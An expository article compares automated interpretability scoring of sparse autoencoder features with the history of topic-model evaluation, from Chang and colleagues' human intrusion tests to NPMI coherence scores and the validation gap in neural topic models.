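# When automated interpretability scores diverge from human understanding of learned features

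## Topic models, sparse autoencoders and what "interpretable" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that learns its behaviour in training, so nobody decides in advance what its individual parts will do. Interpretability research tries to work out what they do. In automated interpretability, researchers use other language models for much of this work. One model, the explainer, reads texts on which a part of the network is active and writes a short explanation of what those texts have in common. Another, the judge, uses the explanation to predict when the part will be active on new texts, and the score measures how accurate those predictions are. These scores let researchers rate thousands of parts that no person will inspect, but they are useful only if the parts that score highly tend to be ones people can understand.

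Researchers who study large text collections ran into a similar problem in the 2000s. They used topic models to sort archives into themes, and chose between models by statistical fit until tests with people cast doubt on that practice. Researchers then developed automatic scores for how readable topics were. Topic modeling and sparse autoencoder research have much in common, including some mathematics.

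### Topic models

A topic model is a statistical model that describes each document as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a probability distribution over words. Blei's *Introduction to Probabilistic Topic Models* explains the simplest one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), through an article called "Seeking Life's Bare (Genetic) Necessities", which uses data analysis to estimate how many genes an organism needs to survive. The article combines genetics, evolution and data analysis. In Blei's illustration, the genetics topic gives "gene" a probability of 0.04, "dna" 0.02 and "genetic" 0.01. The evolution topic gives relatively high probabilities to "life", "evolve" and "organism", and the data analysis topic does the same for "data", "number" and "computer".

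LDA treats the article as the product of a random process. The process first fixes the proportions of the topics in the document. Then, for every word, it picks a topic according to those proportions and picks a word from that topic. The probability of finding a given word at any position is therefore a sum over all the topics:

P(word | document) = Σ P(topic | document) × P(word | topic)

If genetics makes up half of the article and the other topics almost never produce "gene", the probability that any given word is "gene" is about 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.02, regardless of word order.

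Fitting a topic model reverses this process. The algorithm starts with only the words and searches for topics and proportions that make those words likely. Blei fitted 100 topics to 17,000 articles from the journal *Science*. For the article on genes, only a handful of topics received noticeable weight, and the list of most frequent words for one of them began "human, genome, dna, genetic, genes". The algorithm had no information about genetics, so a person has to read the list and supply the label.

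Held-out likelihood, the usual measure of fit, is the probability that a fitted model gives to text it was not trained on. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) set aside 20% of their documents, fitted models to the rest, and computed the average log probability of the words in the unseen part. LDA with 50 topics scored −7.32 per word on *New York Times* articles, a probability of roughly 1 in 1,500. Spreading the probability evenly over the vocabulary would give 1 in 8,269, so the model had learned something about newspaper prose. But the measure depends only on the model's predictions and, as Chang and colleagues point out, does not assess its internal representation, which is the part people read. Blei likewise sees no technical reason why better held-out performance should make a model easier to interpret.

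### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given token. The obvious way to find out what a neuron responds to is to collect the texts on which its activation is high and look for what they have in common.

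Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an image model responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The most discussed explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons. Each property is represented by its own combination of neurons, called a direction, and the directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which two independent properties, each present with probability p, share a single number. The first property adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so a positive value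 indicates the first and a negative value the second. The reading is wrong only when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p², or one input in ten thousand if each property appears in one input in a hundred. Sharing therefore causes few errors when properties are rare, but anyone who looks at the shared number alone will see it respond to two unrelated properties.

Superposition may not fully explain why neurons are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without it and still got polysemantic neurons. They trace this to the training objective. In a toy case with four mutually exclusive properties and one on-off neuron, the loss is about 0.8 if the neuron responds to one property and 0.7 if it responds to two. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Some apparent polysemanticity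 also comes from language itself. A neuron that is active for both the "lender" and "riverside" meanings of "bank" may simply be tracking the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) studied models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters and found that the same word with different meanings consistently produced more overlap than different words with the same meaning.

### Sparse autoencoders

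If properties correspond to overlapping directions, then the directions are better to study than the neurons. Researchers look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activations from a few active features at a time. A feature is one unit of the SAE's hidden layer; some papers call it a latent.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use one of the simplest versions. Let x be the list of activations at one token, 512 numbers long in the smaller of their two main models. The encoder turns x into feature activations c:

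c = ReLU(Mx + b)

M is a matrix with one row for each feature, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The entry cᵢ is the activation of feature i, and the feature is active when cᵢ is above zero. The decoder then builds an approximation x̂ of the original list:

x̂ = Mᵀc = Σ cᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ is row i of M, read as a direction in the space of activations, and Mᵀ is M with rows and columns exchanged. The rebuilt list is thus a sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by its activation. Training adjusts M and b to minimise the loss

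L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which multiplies the sum of the feature activations, ‖c‖₁, by α, a number the researcher picks. A larger α leaves fewer features active and makes the copy less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues also hold every row of M to a fixed length, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening the rows and shrinking the activations to match.

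The hidden layer is usually much wider than x. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion samples of its activity. Recovering 4,096 feature activations from 512 numbers, for example, has no unique answer in general. It is feasible only because nearly all of the activations should be zero at any one token. Later designs get sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

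The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't measure whether people can understand its features. SAE features are often much easier to understand than neurons, but this is an empirical finding with exceptions. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18% to 36% of SAE features still blended different senses of a word.

### Three claims behind one word

"Interpretable" can mean that a human can grasp a feature's meaning intuitively, and so tell texts that activate it from texts that do not. Paulo and Belrose (2025) use the word this way in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. This definition doesn't require anyone to put the meaning into words, and Paulo and Belrose doubt that a short sentence can express the meaning of every interpretable feature.

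More often, calling a feature interpretable means that a one-sentence explanation can be used to predict when the feature is active. Cunningham and colleagues score features by how closely a judge's predictions track the real activations. Among the first five features of one SAE, the explanation "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. The explanation about legal terms sounds as sensible as the one about the letter W. Its low score could be due to a feature without a clear pattern, a badly chosen explanation, or a weak judge.

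Papers report predictive success using several metrics. Correlation, the metric for the scores just quoted, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. AUROC is the chance that the judge ranks a randomly chosen active text above a randomly chosen inactive one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Precision is the share of the texts matching the explanation that also activate the feature. Recall is the share of the feature's active texts that match the explanation.

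*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows why the choice of measure matters with an imaginary neuron that responds only to pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "dog" gets perfect precision but a recall of 0.67, because it misses the cat. "Animal" gets perfect recall but a precision of 0.5. Only "pet" does well on both. The paper's sanity checks test whether a measure penalises explanations that are too narrow or too broad. Correlation passed these checks, but recall alone and AUROC alone did not. Precision and recall swap meanings in papers that treat the feature as a detector of the concept, rather than the explanation as a predictor of the feature.

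The most demanding claim is that the sentence accurately describes what the model computes. An SAE learns from activations alone, so its features could reflect patterns in the training text that the model doesn't use, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledge. Their feature for Arabic script shows what it takes to rule this out. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and the feature has a correlation of 0.74 with an independent estimate of whether the text is Arabic. These figures show that the feature predicts Arabic script, but not that the model uses it. The researchers therefore set the feature to zero, and the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also held the feature at its maximum to check the effect on the text the model generated.

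A description can accurately predict when a feature activates even if the feature has little effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment on neurons that detect French text. Switching off one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. "Responds to French" may describe both neurons equally well, even though the larger model hardly depends on its neuron. The survey therefore distinguishes six strengths of claim about a feature. The weakest is that the activations contain certain information, and the strongest is that an account of the feature correctly predicts what the network will do in cases it was not fitted to.

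### The two fields side by side

Most of the apparatus of topic modelling has a counterpart in work on SAEs.

| | Topic model | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Object described | A document | The activations at one token |
| Building block | Topic | Feature |
| What a person reads | The topic's top words | The texts on which the feature is most active |
| Statistical fit | Held-out likelihood | Reconstruction |
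| Automatic rating | Coherence score: how often the top words occur together in a reference corpus | Automated interpretability score: how well a judge predicts activity |
| Test with people | Word intrusion: find the word that does not belong | Intruder detection: find the text on which the feature is not active |

Some rows match more closely than others. A topic's top words are part of the topic itself, but top activating texts are samples from a corpus and show a feature only at its strongest. For the Arabic feature, the share of active tokens in Arabic script was 98% at high activations and 25% where the feature was barely active. A basic coherence score uses only word counts, whereas an automated interpretability score usually depends on an explainer and a judge, either of which can be wrong. Both fields have a shortage of human checks, though the evidence here is from topic models.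 *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) describes human evaluation of topic models as critical but scarce next to automated metrics.

*Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) combines the two kinds of model by building topic models from SAE features instead of words, and evaluates them with tests borrowed from topic modelling. The topics mostly scored between 2.5 and 2.9 on a coherence scale from 1 to 3, although ordinary word-based models did better in some cases.

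*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) goes further and derives the SAE loss from a topic model. It starts with LDA and replaces the document's words with an embedding, a single list of numbers that a neural network computes for a whole text or image. As in LDA, the model fixes the topic proportions and then repeatedly picks a topic. Where LDA would then add a word, this model draws a direction near the topic's average direction, scales it by a randomly drawn strength, and adds it to a running total. The embedding is that total plus a little random noise.

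The derivation needs three assumptions: that the contributions are very many and very small, that every contribution from a topic points exactly along the topic's average direction, and that the total strengths of different topics are independent. The embedding x is then Wc plus noise, where the columns of W are the topic directions and c lists the total strength of each topic. Girrbach and Akata look for the maximum a posteriori estimate of c, which is the most probable value given the data and the prior assumptions. If all topic proportions are equally likely beforehand, and large total strengths are exponentially less likely than small ones, finding that estimate means minimising

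‖x − Wc‖² / 2σ² + r‖c‖₁, with no entry of c below zero

where σ² is the variance of the noise and r sets how quickly large strengths become improbable. Multiplying through by 2σ² gives the SAE loss, with 2σ²r in the place of α. The sparsity penalty thus has a reading in the language of topic models, as a prior expectation that a document's total topic strength is small. A similar argument covers TopK, with a hard limit on the number of active topics instead of the first assumption.

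The equivalence is somewhat looser than the paper's title suggests. One step treats the strengths a document happens to receive as equal to its underlying topic proportions. This is accurate when a parameter governing total strength is large, but the penalty takes its familiar form only when that parameter equals 1. The experiments also use embeddings of whole documents and images, while most interpretability work applies SAEs to activations at single tokens. The new model contains no distributions over words, so Girrbach and Akata had to fit these afterwards to apply the usual tests. At 50 topics, a language model picked out the intruding word in their topics 54% of the time on average over five text collections, against 45% for the best rival method. They conclude that SAE features are best understood as themes that combine to make up an embedding, and are less suited to steering a model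 one feature at a time.

None of this shows that evaluation fails in the same way in both fields, because the derivation relates two kinds of model and does not include a reader, an explanation or a judge. Even for LDA, whose mathematics was fully known, Chang and colleagues had to ask people to find out whether a better-fitting model would have more readable topics.

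## Topic models that predicted text better and read worse

Before 2009, researchers who proposed a new topic model usually reported its held-out likelihood and printed a few of its topics for readers to inspect. Some also tried the model on an outside task, such as finding relevant documents. Hardly anyone measured whether people could understand the topics, although Rexa, a search engine for scholarly papers, was already showing topics to its users as themes. Chang and colleagues measured understanding by paying people to do two short tasks. One tests whether a topic's words belong together, and the other whether a document's topics fit the document.

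### Three models and two collections of articles

The researchers compared three topic models, which differ in what they assume about the proportions of topics in a document.

Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), the oldest of the three, makes no assumption about how topic proportions are distributed. It fits separate proportions for every document, so the number of fitted values grows with the collection. LDA assumes that the proportions come from a probability distribution under which the shares of different topics are nearly independent. For each document, the correlated topic model (CTM) draws one number per topic from a normal distribution in which the numbers can be correlated, then exponentiates them and divides by their total. Draws of 2, 1 and 0 become proportions of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If articles about genetics often discuss medicine, CTM can learn this, while LDA mostly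 cannot.

Chang and colleagues trained each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics on two collections, which gave 18 fitted models. The first collection held 8,447 *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, with about a million words. The second held 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with about three million words. The researchers removed very common words and words that occurred in fewer than five documents. They also removed proper nouns, because the tasks had required too much encyclopedic knowledge from workers in early trials.

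The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and needed no special training. Each job consisted of ten tasks and paid between 7 and 15 cents. Eight workers did each job. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues later judged that too few in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) and put the minimum at fifteen. Chang and colleagues said in their conference talk that they used 50 topics and 100 documents from each of the 18 fitted models.

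### Word intrusion

In the word intrusion task, a worker sees six words in random order and picks the one that does not belong. Five are the most probable words of a topic. The researchers draw the sixth, the intruder, at random from words that have low probability in this topic but high probability in another topic of the same model.

The intruder's low probability in the topic makes it unlikely to belong to the same subject. Its high probability in another topic prevents workers from spotting it just because it is a strange word. *A Novel Measure for Coherence in Statistical Topic Models* (Morstatter and Liu, 2016) describes choosing intruders only by their low probability in the topic, and one of its tasks placed "bubblegrunge" among "film", "series", "show", "television" and "films". A worker can pick out "bubblegrunge" because it is strange, without noticing that the other words are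 about film and television.

If the five topic words make sense together, the intruder should be easy to find. Most people quickly pick "apple" out of "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". The words "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire" have no common theme, so people guess, with a one in six chance of being right. The researchers told workers to consider word meanings and ignore grammar and spelling. They also showed workers the "correct" answer afterwards, presented as another user's response, to make the task more engaging. In small trials, this did not bias the answers.

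The score for a topic is its model precision, the fraction of workers who pick the intruder:

MP = (1/S) Σ 1(iₛ = ω)

S is the number of workers, iₛ is the word that worker s picked, and ω is the intruder. 1(iₛ = ω) equals 1 if worker s picked the intruder and 0 otherwise. With eight workers, model precision can only be a multiple of 0.125.

The top words of one topic from the 50-topic LDA model of the *Times* were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers who saw it (87.5%) chose "taxis" as the intruder. But "taxis" was one of the model's own words, so all seven answers counted as wrong. At most one worker found the real intruder, so the topic's model precision was at most 0.125. A topic with the words "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting" scored high because none of its own words stood out.

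The low score for the first topic is reasonable if one odd word makes the whole topic confusing, but harder to defend if readers overlook that word. *Machine Reading Tea Leaves* (Lau, Newman and Baldwin, 2014) reused the 2009 topics and asked new workers to rate directly how well the words went together, with the intruders removed. One Wikipedia topic about business also contained the word "loch". Workers in the intrusion task had tended to pick "loch" as the intruder, and the topic's model precision was only 0.25. Yet its direct rating was 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

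Model precision can also overrate a topic. It depends on how far the topic's words are from the intruder, so a loose collection of words can still score well if the intruder is even further away. To measure how close the topic's words are to each other, Morstatter and Liu asked workers to pick two misfits out of six words. The first choice should be the intruder. If the remaining words belong together, workers have no good second choice, and their second choices scatter. Morstatter and Liu measured this scatter with entropy, with a higher value meaning a more coherent topic. A topic with the words "canada", "canadian", "north", "ontario" and "http" had perfect model precision but scored only 0.202 on the new measure, most likely because many workers chose "http" second. The topic about film and television scored 1.

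Across the 185 topics in that study, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.09. The unusual intruders may be partly responsible, because if words like "bubblegrunge" give almost every topic a high model precision, there is little variation left to correlate with the other measure.

### Topic intrusion

A model can have readable topics and still assign them to the wrong documents. In the topic intrusion task, workers see a document's title and first few sentences, along with four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three are the topics with the highest proportions in the document. The fourth is an intruder, chosen at random from the topics with low proportions, and workers have to find it. Workers see less of the document than the model used, but newspaper and encyclopedia articles usually summarise their subject at the beginning.

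Chang and colleagues scored this task with a measure called topic log odds, which gives partial credit. Let θ be the proportion of the document that the model assigns to a topic. Then

TLO = (1/S) Σ (log θ(intruder) − log θ(topic picked by worker s))

A worker who finds the intruder contributes zero, since the two terms are equal. In an example from the Chang and colleagues talk, the intruder has a proportion of 0.05. A worker who instead chooses a topic with a proportion of 0.15 contributes log(0.05/0.15), or −1.1, and one who chooses the document's main topic, with a proportion of 0.5, contributes log(0.05/0.5), or −2.3. If six of eight workers find the intruder and the other two each make a different one of these mistakes, the topic log odds are (−1.1 − 2.3)/8, or about −0.43, compared with a best possible score of zero.

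Workers agreed with the model most on documents about a single, well-defined subject. The Wikipedia article "Lindy Hop", about a dance, was near the top of the range for the 50-topic LDA model. The article "Book", which deals with history, science and commerce, was near the bottom, and workers often disagreed with the model about which topics belonged to it.

### Likelihood and the human results

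The upper rows of this table show the average log probability per held-out word. Values closer to zero are better, and the best value in each row is in bold. The bottom two rows show the results of the tests with people.

| | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 50 topics | **−7.3214** | −7.3335 | −7.3384 |
| *New York Times*, 100 topics | −7.2761 | **−7.2647** | −7.2834 |
| *New York Times*, 150 topics | −7.2477 | −7.2467 | **−7.2382** |
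| Wikipedia, 50 topics | **−7.5257** | −7.5332 | −7.5378 |
| Wikipedia, 100 topics | −7.4629 | **−7.4385** | −7.4748 |
| Wikipedia, 150 topics | −7.4266 | **−7.3872** | −7.4355 |
| Word intrusion | Best in most cases | Worst overall | Declines as topics are added |
| Topic intrusion | Generally better than CTM | Worst overall | Generally better than CTM |

Chang and colleagues say that CTM usually predicts best and does worst in human evaluations. Their results support the second claim more clearly than the first, because CTM has the best likelihood in only three of the six rows. LDA is ahead in both rows with 50 topics, and pLSI is ahead with 150 topics on the *Times*.

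CTM does better on the paper's other measure of fit, predictive rank. The researchers ranked the whole vocabulary by the probability the model gave each word in a test document, then averaged the ranks of the words that actually occurred. CTM had the lowest, and therefore best, average rank in five of the six comparisons. With 150 Wikipedia topics, its average rank was 852 out of 15,273 words, against 930 for LDA and 945 for pLSI.

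The differences in likelihood are small. Within a row, the best and worst models are 0.01 to 0.05 apart, so the better one gives each word a probability 1% to 5% higher. These gaps can still be strong evidence about which model fits better, because they accumulate over a document. In the last Wikipedia row, CTM and LDA differ by 0.039, which makes a 300-word article more than 100,000 times as probable under CTM. But nobody would expect a reader to notice a 4% advantage per word in a list of five words. The human scores were also fairly close, with average model precision ranging from roughly 0.65 to 0.80 across the fitted models, and the paper includes no significance tests for the differences.

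Chang and colleagues plotted the human scores against likelihood and drew a regression line for each model. For word intrusion the lines slope down, so the versions of a model that predicted text better tended to have less coherent topics. But each line has only three points per collection, for 50, 100 and 150 topics. Adding topics always raised the likelihood, by a total of 0.07 to 0.15, which is more than any difference between models with the same number of topics. We therefore can't tell from the downward slopes whether people were reacting to the better fit or to the larger number of topics.

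The pattern is weaker still for topic intrusion. The plot's caption describes downward slopes for both tasks, but according to the text, topic log odds were nearly constant for LDA and pLSI as topics were added. Only CTM showed a clear negative relationship.

The paper's abstract says that models with better held-out likelihood "may infer less semantically meaningful topics". Its discussion goes further and says that the traditional measures are negatively correlated with topic quality. Later papers, including those by Lau and colleagues and Hoyle and colleagues, usually repeat the stronger claim, but the data support the weaker one better. A researcher who chose among these models by likelihood would often have picked CTM, whose topics people found hardest to read, so likelihood is a poor guide to readability. Showing that better fit generally makes topics worse would take more than three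 models and three sizes.

### Finer topics, correlated topics and the scoring itself

Chang and colleagues suggest that finer topics are less useful to people. A model with 150 topics can split what a reader would treat as one theme, and the resulting word lists may be harder to tell apart. pLSI's decline in the word intrusion task fits this idea. But topic log odds hardly changed for LDA and pLSI, when they should also have fallen if finer topics were generally harder to use. Morstatter and Liu also fitted LDA to 10,000 Wikipedia articles with 10, 25, 50 and 100 topics, and the median score on their two-misfit test stayed about the same. Finer topics may have made some models harder to interpret in 2009, but the effect doesn't appear with every model and test.

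The researchers also mention overfitting for pLSI, where a model learns peculiarities of its training documents that do not carry over to new ones. Overfitting usually makes held-out likelihood worse, but for pLSI it kept improving up to 150 topics. The way they calculated likelihood could have hidden the problem. They estimated each test document's topic proportions from its words, then computed the probability of those same words. A model with many topics has more freedom to fit its proportions to those words, so some of the apparent gain from extra topics may come from this step.

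They suggest that CTM scored poorly partly because of how the test chooses intruders. An intruder has to be probable in another topic, and in CTM that topic may be closely related to the one on display. If a topic about genetics gets an intruder from a topic about medicine, workers will struggle to find it, and model precision will fall, even when the genetics words go together perfectly.

Lau and colleagues found cases of this kind in the 2009 data. In one, the intruder "village" appeared with "census", "ethnic", "female", "male" and "population". Only a quarter of the workers found it, but the topic's direct rating was 0.92 out of 1. In another, the intruder "singer" appeared with "composer", "jazz", "music", "opera" and "piano". That topic had the highest possible rating, but only 63% of the workers found the intruder.

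The direct ratings, which use no intruders, help show how much this matters. If related intruders had unfairly lowered CTM's scores, its topics should have done much better in the direct ratings, and the two methods should have ranked the models differently. The methods did often disagree about individual topics, with correlations of 0.67 on Wikipedia and 0.64 on the *Times*. But when Lau and colleagues averaged over all the topics of each fitted model, the correlations rose to 0.90 and 0.915. Badly chosen intruders therefore add a lot of noise to the score of a single topic, but they probably explain only a small part of the differences between models. Because this conclusion comes from nine fitted models per collection, some bias against CTM is still possible.

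Nobody has checked topic log odds in the same way, and its formula could penalize CTM. A worker's mistake lowers the score more when the model gave the intruder a very small proportion. If a worker picks a topic with a proportion of 0.5 instead of the intruder, the score is −2.3 when the intruder's proportion is 0.05 and −6.2 when it is 0.001. The settings that Chang and colleagues used for LDA and pLSI in effect add one imaginary word to every topic in every document, so in a 300-word article and a model with 100 topics, every topic's proportion is at least 1/400, or 0.0025. CTM has no such minimum, so if it gave unrelated topics much smaller proportions, it would have scored lower for the same human errors.

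Model precision in the word intrusion task was also lower for topics whose displayed words had more senses in WordNet, a database of English word meanings, with an average correlation of −0.235. It was slightly higher when the words were close in meaning, but that correlation was only 0.109. On Morstatter and Liu's two-misfit test, a closely related measure of distance in meaning had a correlation of −0.844 with the human results, so topics whose words were further apart in meaning tended to score lower on coherence. The difference between the two tests is further evidence that word intrusion measures more than how well the topic's own words fit together.

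In their talk, Chang and colleagues list the fitting method and the models' settings among the questions for future work. They fitted LDA and CTM with one family of approximations and pLSI with another, and fixed LDA's main setting at 1. Different choices could have changed both the likelihoods and the topics.

### A substitute for human judges

Chang and colleagues still thought the results supported using topic models to explore large collections. Random guessing in the word intrusion task would give a model precision of about 0.17, and every model's average was far above that. They advised developers to evaluate models on real tasks instead of optimising likelihood.

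They also proposed building human judgment into the development of models, either by using people's answers in training or by creating "a computational proxy that simulates human judgments". The tests with people had been cheap. At the rates and quantities the researchers gave, the workers' pay totaled about $150 to $325. But a developer who tries hundreds of settings would need new answers from people for each one, whereas a program could score all the resulting topics by itself.

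## How coherence scores replaced human judges of topics

Chang and colleagues had asked for a program that could replace their paid workers, and within a year researchers had one. It counted how often a topic's top words occur near each other in a large body of text such as Wikipedia. These coherence scores matched human ratings well on the topic models of the time, so developers began using them to choose between models. Ten years later, developers were applying the same scores to very different models and had largely stopped asking people to rate topics.

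### Counting words that occur together

The most common coherence score is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). To compute it, a program slides a window, usually ten words wide, over a reference corpus. P(v) is the share of windows that contain the word v, and P(v, w) is the share that contain both v and w. The score for the pair is

NPMI(v, w) = log[P(v, w) / (P(v) × P(w))] / −log P(v, w)

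Suppose two words each appear in a window with probability 0.01. If they were independent, they would share a window with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. If they actually share one with probability 0.001, they occur together ten times as often as chance predicts. The numerator is then log 10, or 2.30, the denominator is −log 0.001, or 6.91, and the NPMI is about 0.33. The NPMI is 0 for independent words and 1 for words that only occur together. A topic's score is the average NPMI over all pairs of its top words, which is 45 pairs for ten words.

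The numerator alone is pointwise mutual information (PMI), an older measure that favors rare words. Two words that occur only together have a PMI of 4.6 if their probability is 0.01, and 9.2 if it is 0.0001. Dividing by −log P(v, w) brings both to 1. Lau and colleagues, who introduced NPMI as a score for topics, found that the correction mattered. Human raters gave the top rating to both "album, band, music, release, song" and "electron, laser, magnetic, voltage, wavelength". On a scale from 0 to 1, the music topic scored 0.37 with PMI and the physics topic scored 0.54, mainly because "album" is about 40 times as common as "electron". With NPMI, they scored 0.56 and 0.52.

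Rare words can keep some advantage after the correction. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so programs add a tiny number such as 10⁻¹² to P(v, w) for pairs that never occur together. Lim and Lauw (2024), in *Aligning Human and Computational Coherence Evaluations*, warn that researchers underestimate the effects of this choice. With 10⁻¹², such a pair scores −0.67 if both words have a probability of 0.01, but only −0.33 if both have a probability of 0.0001. A topic made of rare words therefore loses less for each pair that never occurs together.

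### Checks against human ratings

In *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010) fitted LDA to 55,000 news articles and 12,000 books. Nine people rated 237 of the topics from 1 (useless) to 3 (useful), judging a topic useful if it could serve as a heading in a search interface. The researchers tried 15 ways of predicting the ratings, including Google searches and distances between words in WordNet. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) computed on Wikipedia was the most reliable. Its best rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.78 for news and 0.77 for books, compared with 0.79 and 0.82 between one rater and the other eight.

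Mimno, Wallach and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models*, turned to specialists. Two experts from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) judged 148 topics from a model of medical abstracts, and marked 90 as good, 21 as intermediate and 37 as bad. Many of the flawed topics were chains. "Acids" goes with "fatty" and also with "nucleic", but fatty acids and nucleic acids are separate subjects. Such a topic should be visible in simple counts, because few documents contain both "fatty" and "nucleic". The researchers' score adds up the following quantity over all pairs of top words:

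log[(D(v, w) + 1) / D(w)]

D(w) is the number of documents that contain w, the higher-ranked word of the pair, and D(v, w) is the number that contain both. The counts come from the documents the model was fitted to, so the score needs no outside corpus. It separated good topics from the rest with an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.64 for PMI. It could also detect faults that word intrusion missed. In one bad topic, which linked cannabinoids to an unrelated receptor, eight of ten specialists still found the intruder, "virus".

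Lau and colleagues then tested several scores on the 18 fitted models from 2009, using the direct ratings they had collected. When they averaged the scores of all the topics in each model, NPMI's correlation with the human ratings was 0.90 across the nine Wikipedia models and 0.98 across the nine *New York Times* models. On individual topics, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.74, at least as good as a single human rater's correlations with the other raters, which were 0.62 and 0.63.

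The formula from the NIH study had easily beaten PMI on medical abstracts, but here it did worse than NPMI on individual topics, with a correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.58. This may be partly because Lau and colleagues had changed the formula to use a reference corpus and a sliding window. Which score worked best already depended on the texts and on how researchers counted word co-occurrences.

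According to Hoyle and colleagues, NPMI became the standard way to compare topic models because of this study. But the study's evidence about whole models was weaker than the correlations suggest, because it covered only nine models. Even if the nine had been independent, an observed correlation of 0.90 would be compatible with a true value between about 0.59 and 0.98. They were not independent, since they were three types of model in three sizes, and all three types dated from before 2009.

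### From measure to target

Mimno and colleagues also built an early topic model around a coherence score. When the usual fitting procedure for LDA assigns a word to a topic, that word becomes more probable in the topic. Their version also raises the probability of words that often appear in the same documents as that word, which clearly increased average coherence.

The researchers recognised that optimising for coherence could make it a less reliable measure of topic quality, so they had their experts judge topics again. They fitted the new model and ordinary LDA with 200 topics each and shuffled the topics together. The experts then judged 200 of them without knowing which model each came from. Coherence still predicted which topics were bad, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two models. The new model had a better coherence score than LDA, but its share of bad topics was not significantly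 lower (13.5% compared with 16.5%).

Most later developers skipped this second check. From the mid-2010s, many of them worked on neural topic models, which fit topics with neural networks. Hoyle and colleagues examined 40 papers that proposed such models. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier methods, but none included a systematic human evaluation. Of the 36 that reported a coherence score, 26 used NPMI, and only ten named their reference corpus. Several counted co-occurrences over whole documents instead of short windows, although nobody had compared that version of NPMI with human judgments. Other researchers still collected human ratings, but mostly to study the scores themselves.

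Researchers had validated coherence scores on older models, then relied on them for models that produced noticeably different topics, which Hoyle and colleagues call a validation gap. In their comparison, one of the best LDA topics was "album, band, music, song, released", with an NPMI of 0.285, and one of the best from a neural model was "spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae", with 0.456. Some neural models had much higher NPMI than any model in the study by Lau and colleagues, so treating those values as a sign of even more readable topics meant extrapolating beyond the human data.

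Coherence scores replaced human judges through steps that each seemed reasonable. Researchers validated the scores as a cheap proxy for human ratings, and then the models changed. A higher score became the normal evidence that a new model was an improvement. Because the score had a published validation, developers saw little reason to pay for human ratings again. Hoyle and colleagues ask whether Goodhart's law applies: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

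That could happen in two ways. Developers may find changes that raise the score without helping readers. Or new models may differ from old ones in ways that affect the score and readers differently, even if nobody has optimised for the score. The second round of expert judgments in 2011 tested the first possibility and found that the score still largely tracked the experts' judgments, but only for a close relative of LDA. Nobody had comparable evidence for neural models until Hoyle and colleagues collected it.

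### Three models and two human tests

Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with two neural models. The Dirichlet variational autoencoder (D-VAE) resembles LDA, except that a topic's word weights do not have to be probabilities. The embedded topic model (ETM) builds its topics from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words used in similar contexts close together. The researchers fitted each model with 50 topics, once to Wikipedia articles and once to *New York Times* articles. They tried 164 combinations of settings for each type of model and kept those that produced the highest NPMI.

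At least 15 people then judged each topic in each of two tests. In the word intrusion test, they saw five of the topic's top ten words plus one intruder, and looked for the intruder. In the other test, they saw all ten words and rated how related the words were from 1 to 3. The two tests and a pilot study cost $2,084.91 in total.

D-VAE had clearly the highest NPMI, and LDA was clearly second. The human results were much closer together, with average accuracies of 0.7 to 0.8 in word intrusion and average ratings of 2.5 to 2.8. People were better at finding intruders in D-VAE's topics but rated LDA's topics higher. A developer would have reported a decisive improvement over LDA if they had seen only the NPMI results, but would have kept LDA if they had seen only the human ratings.

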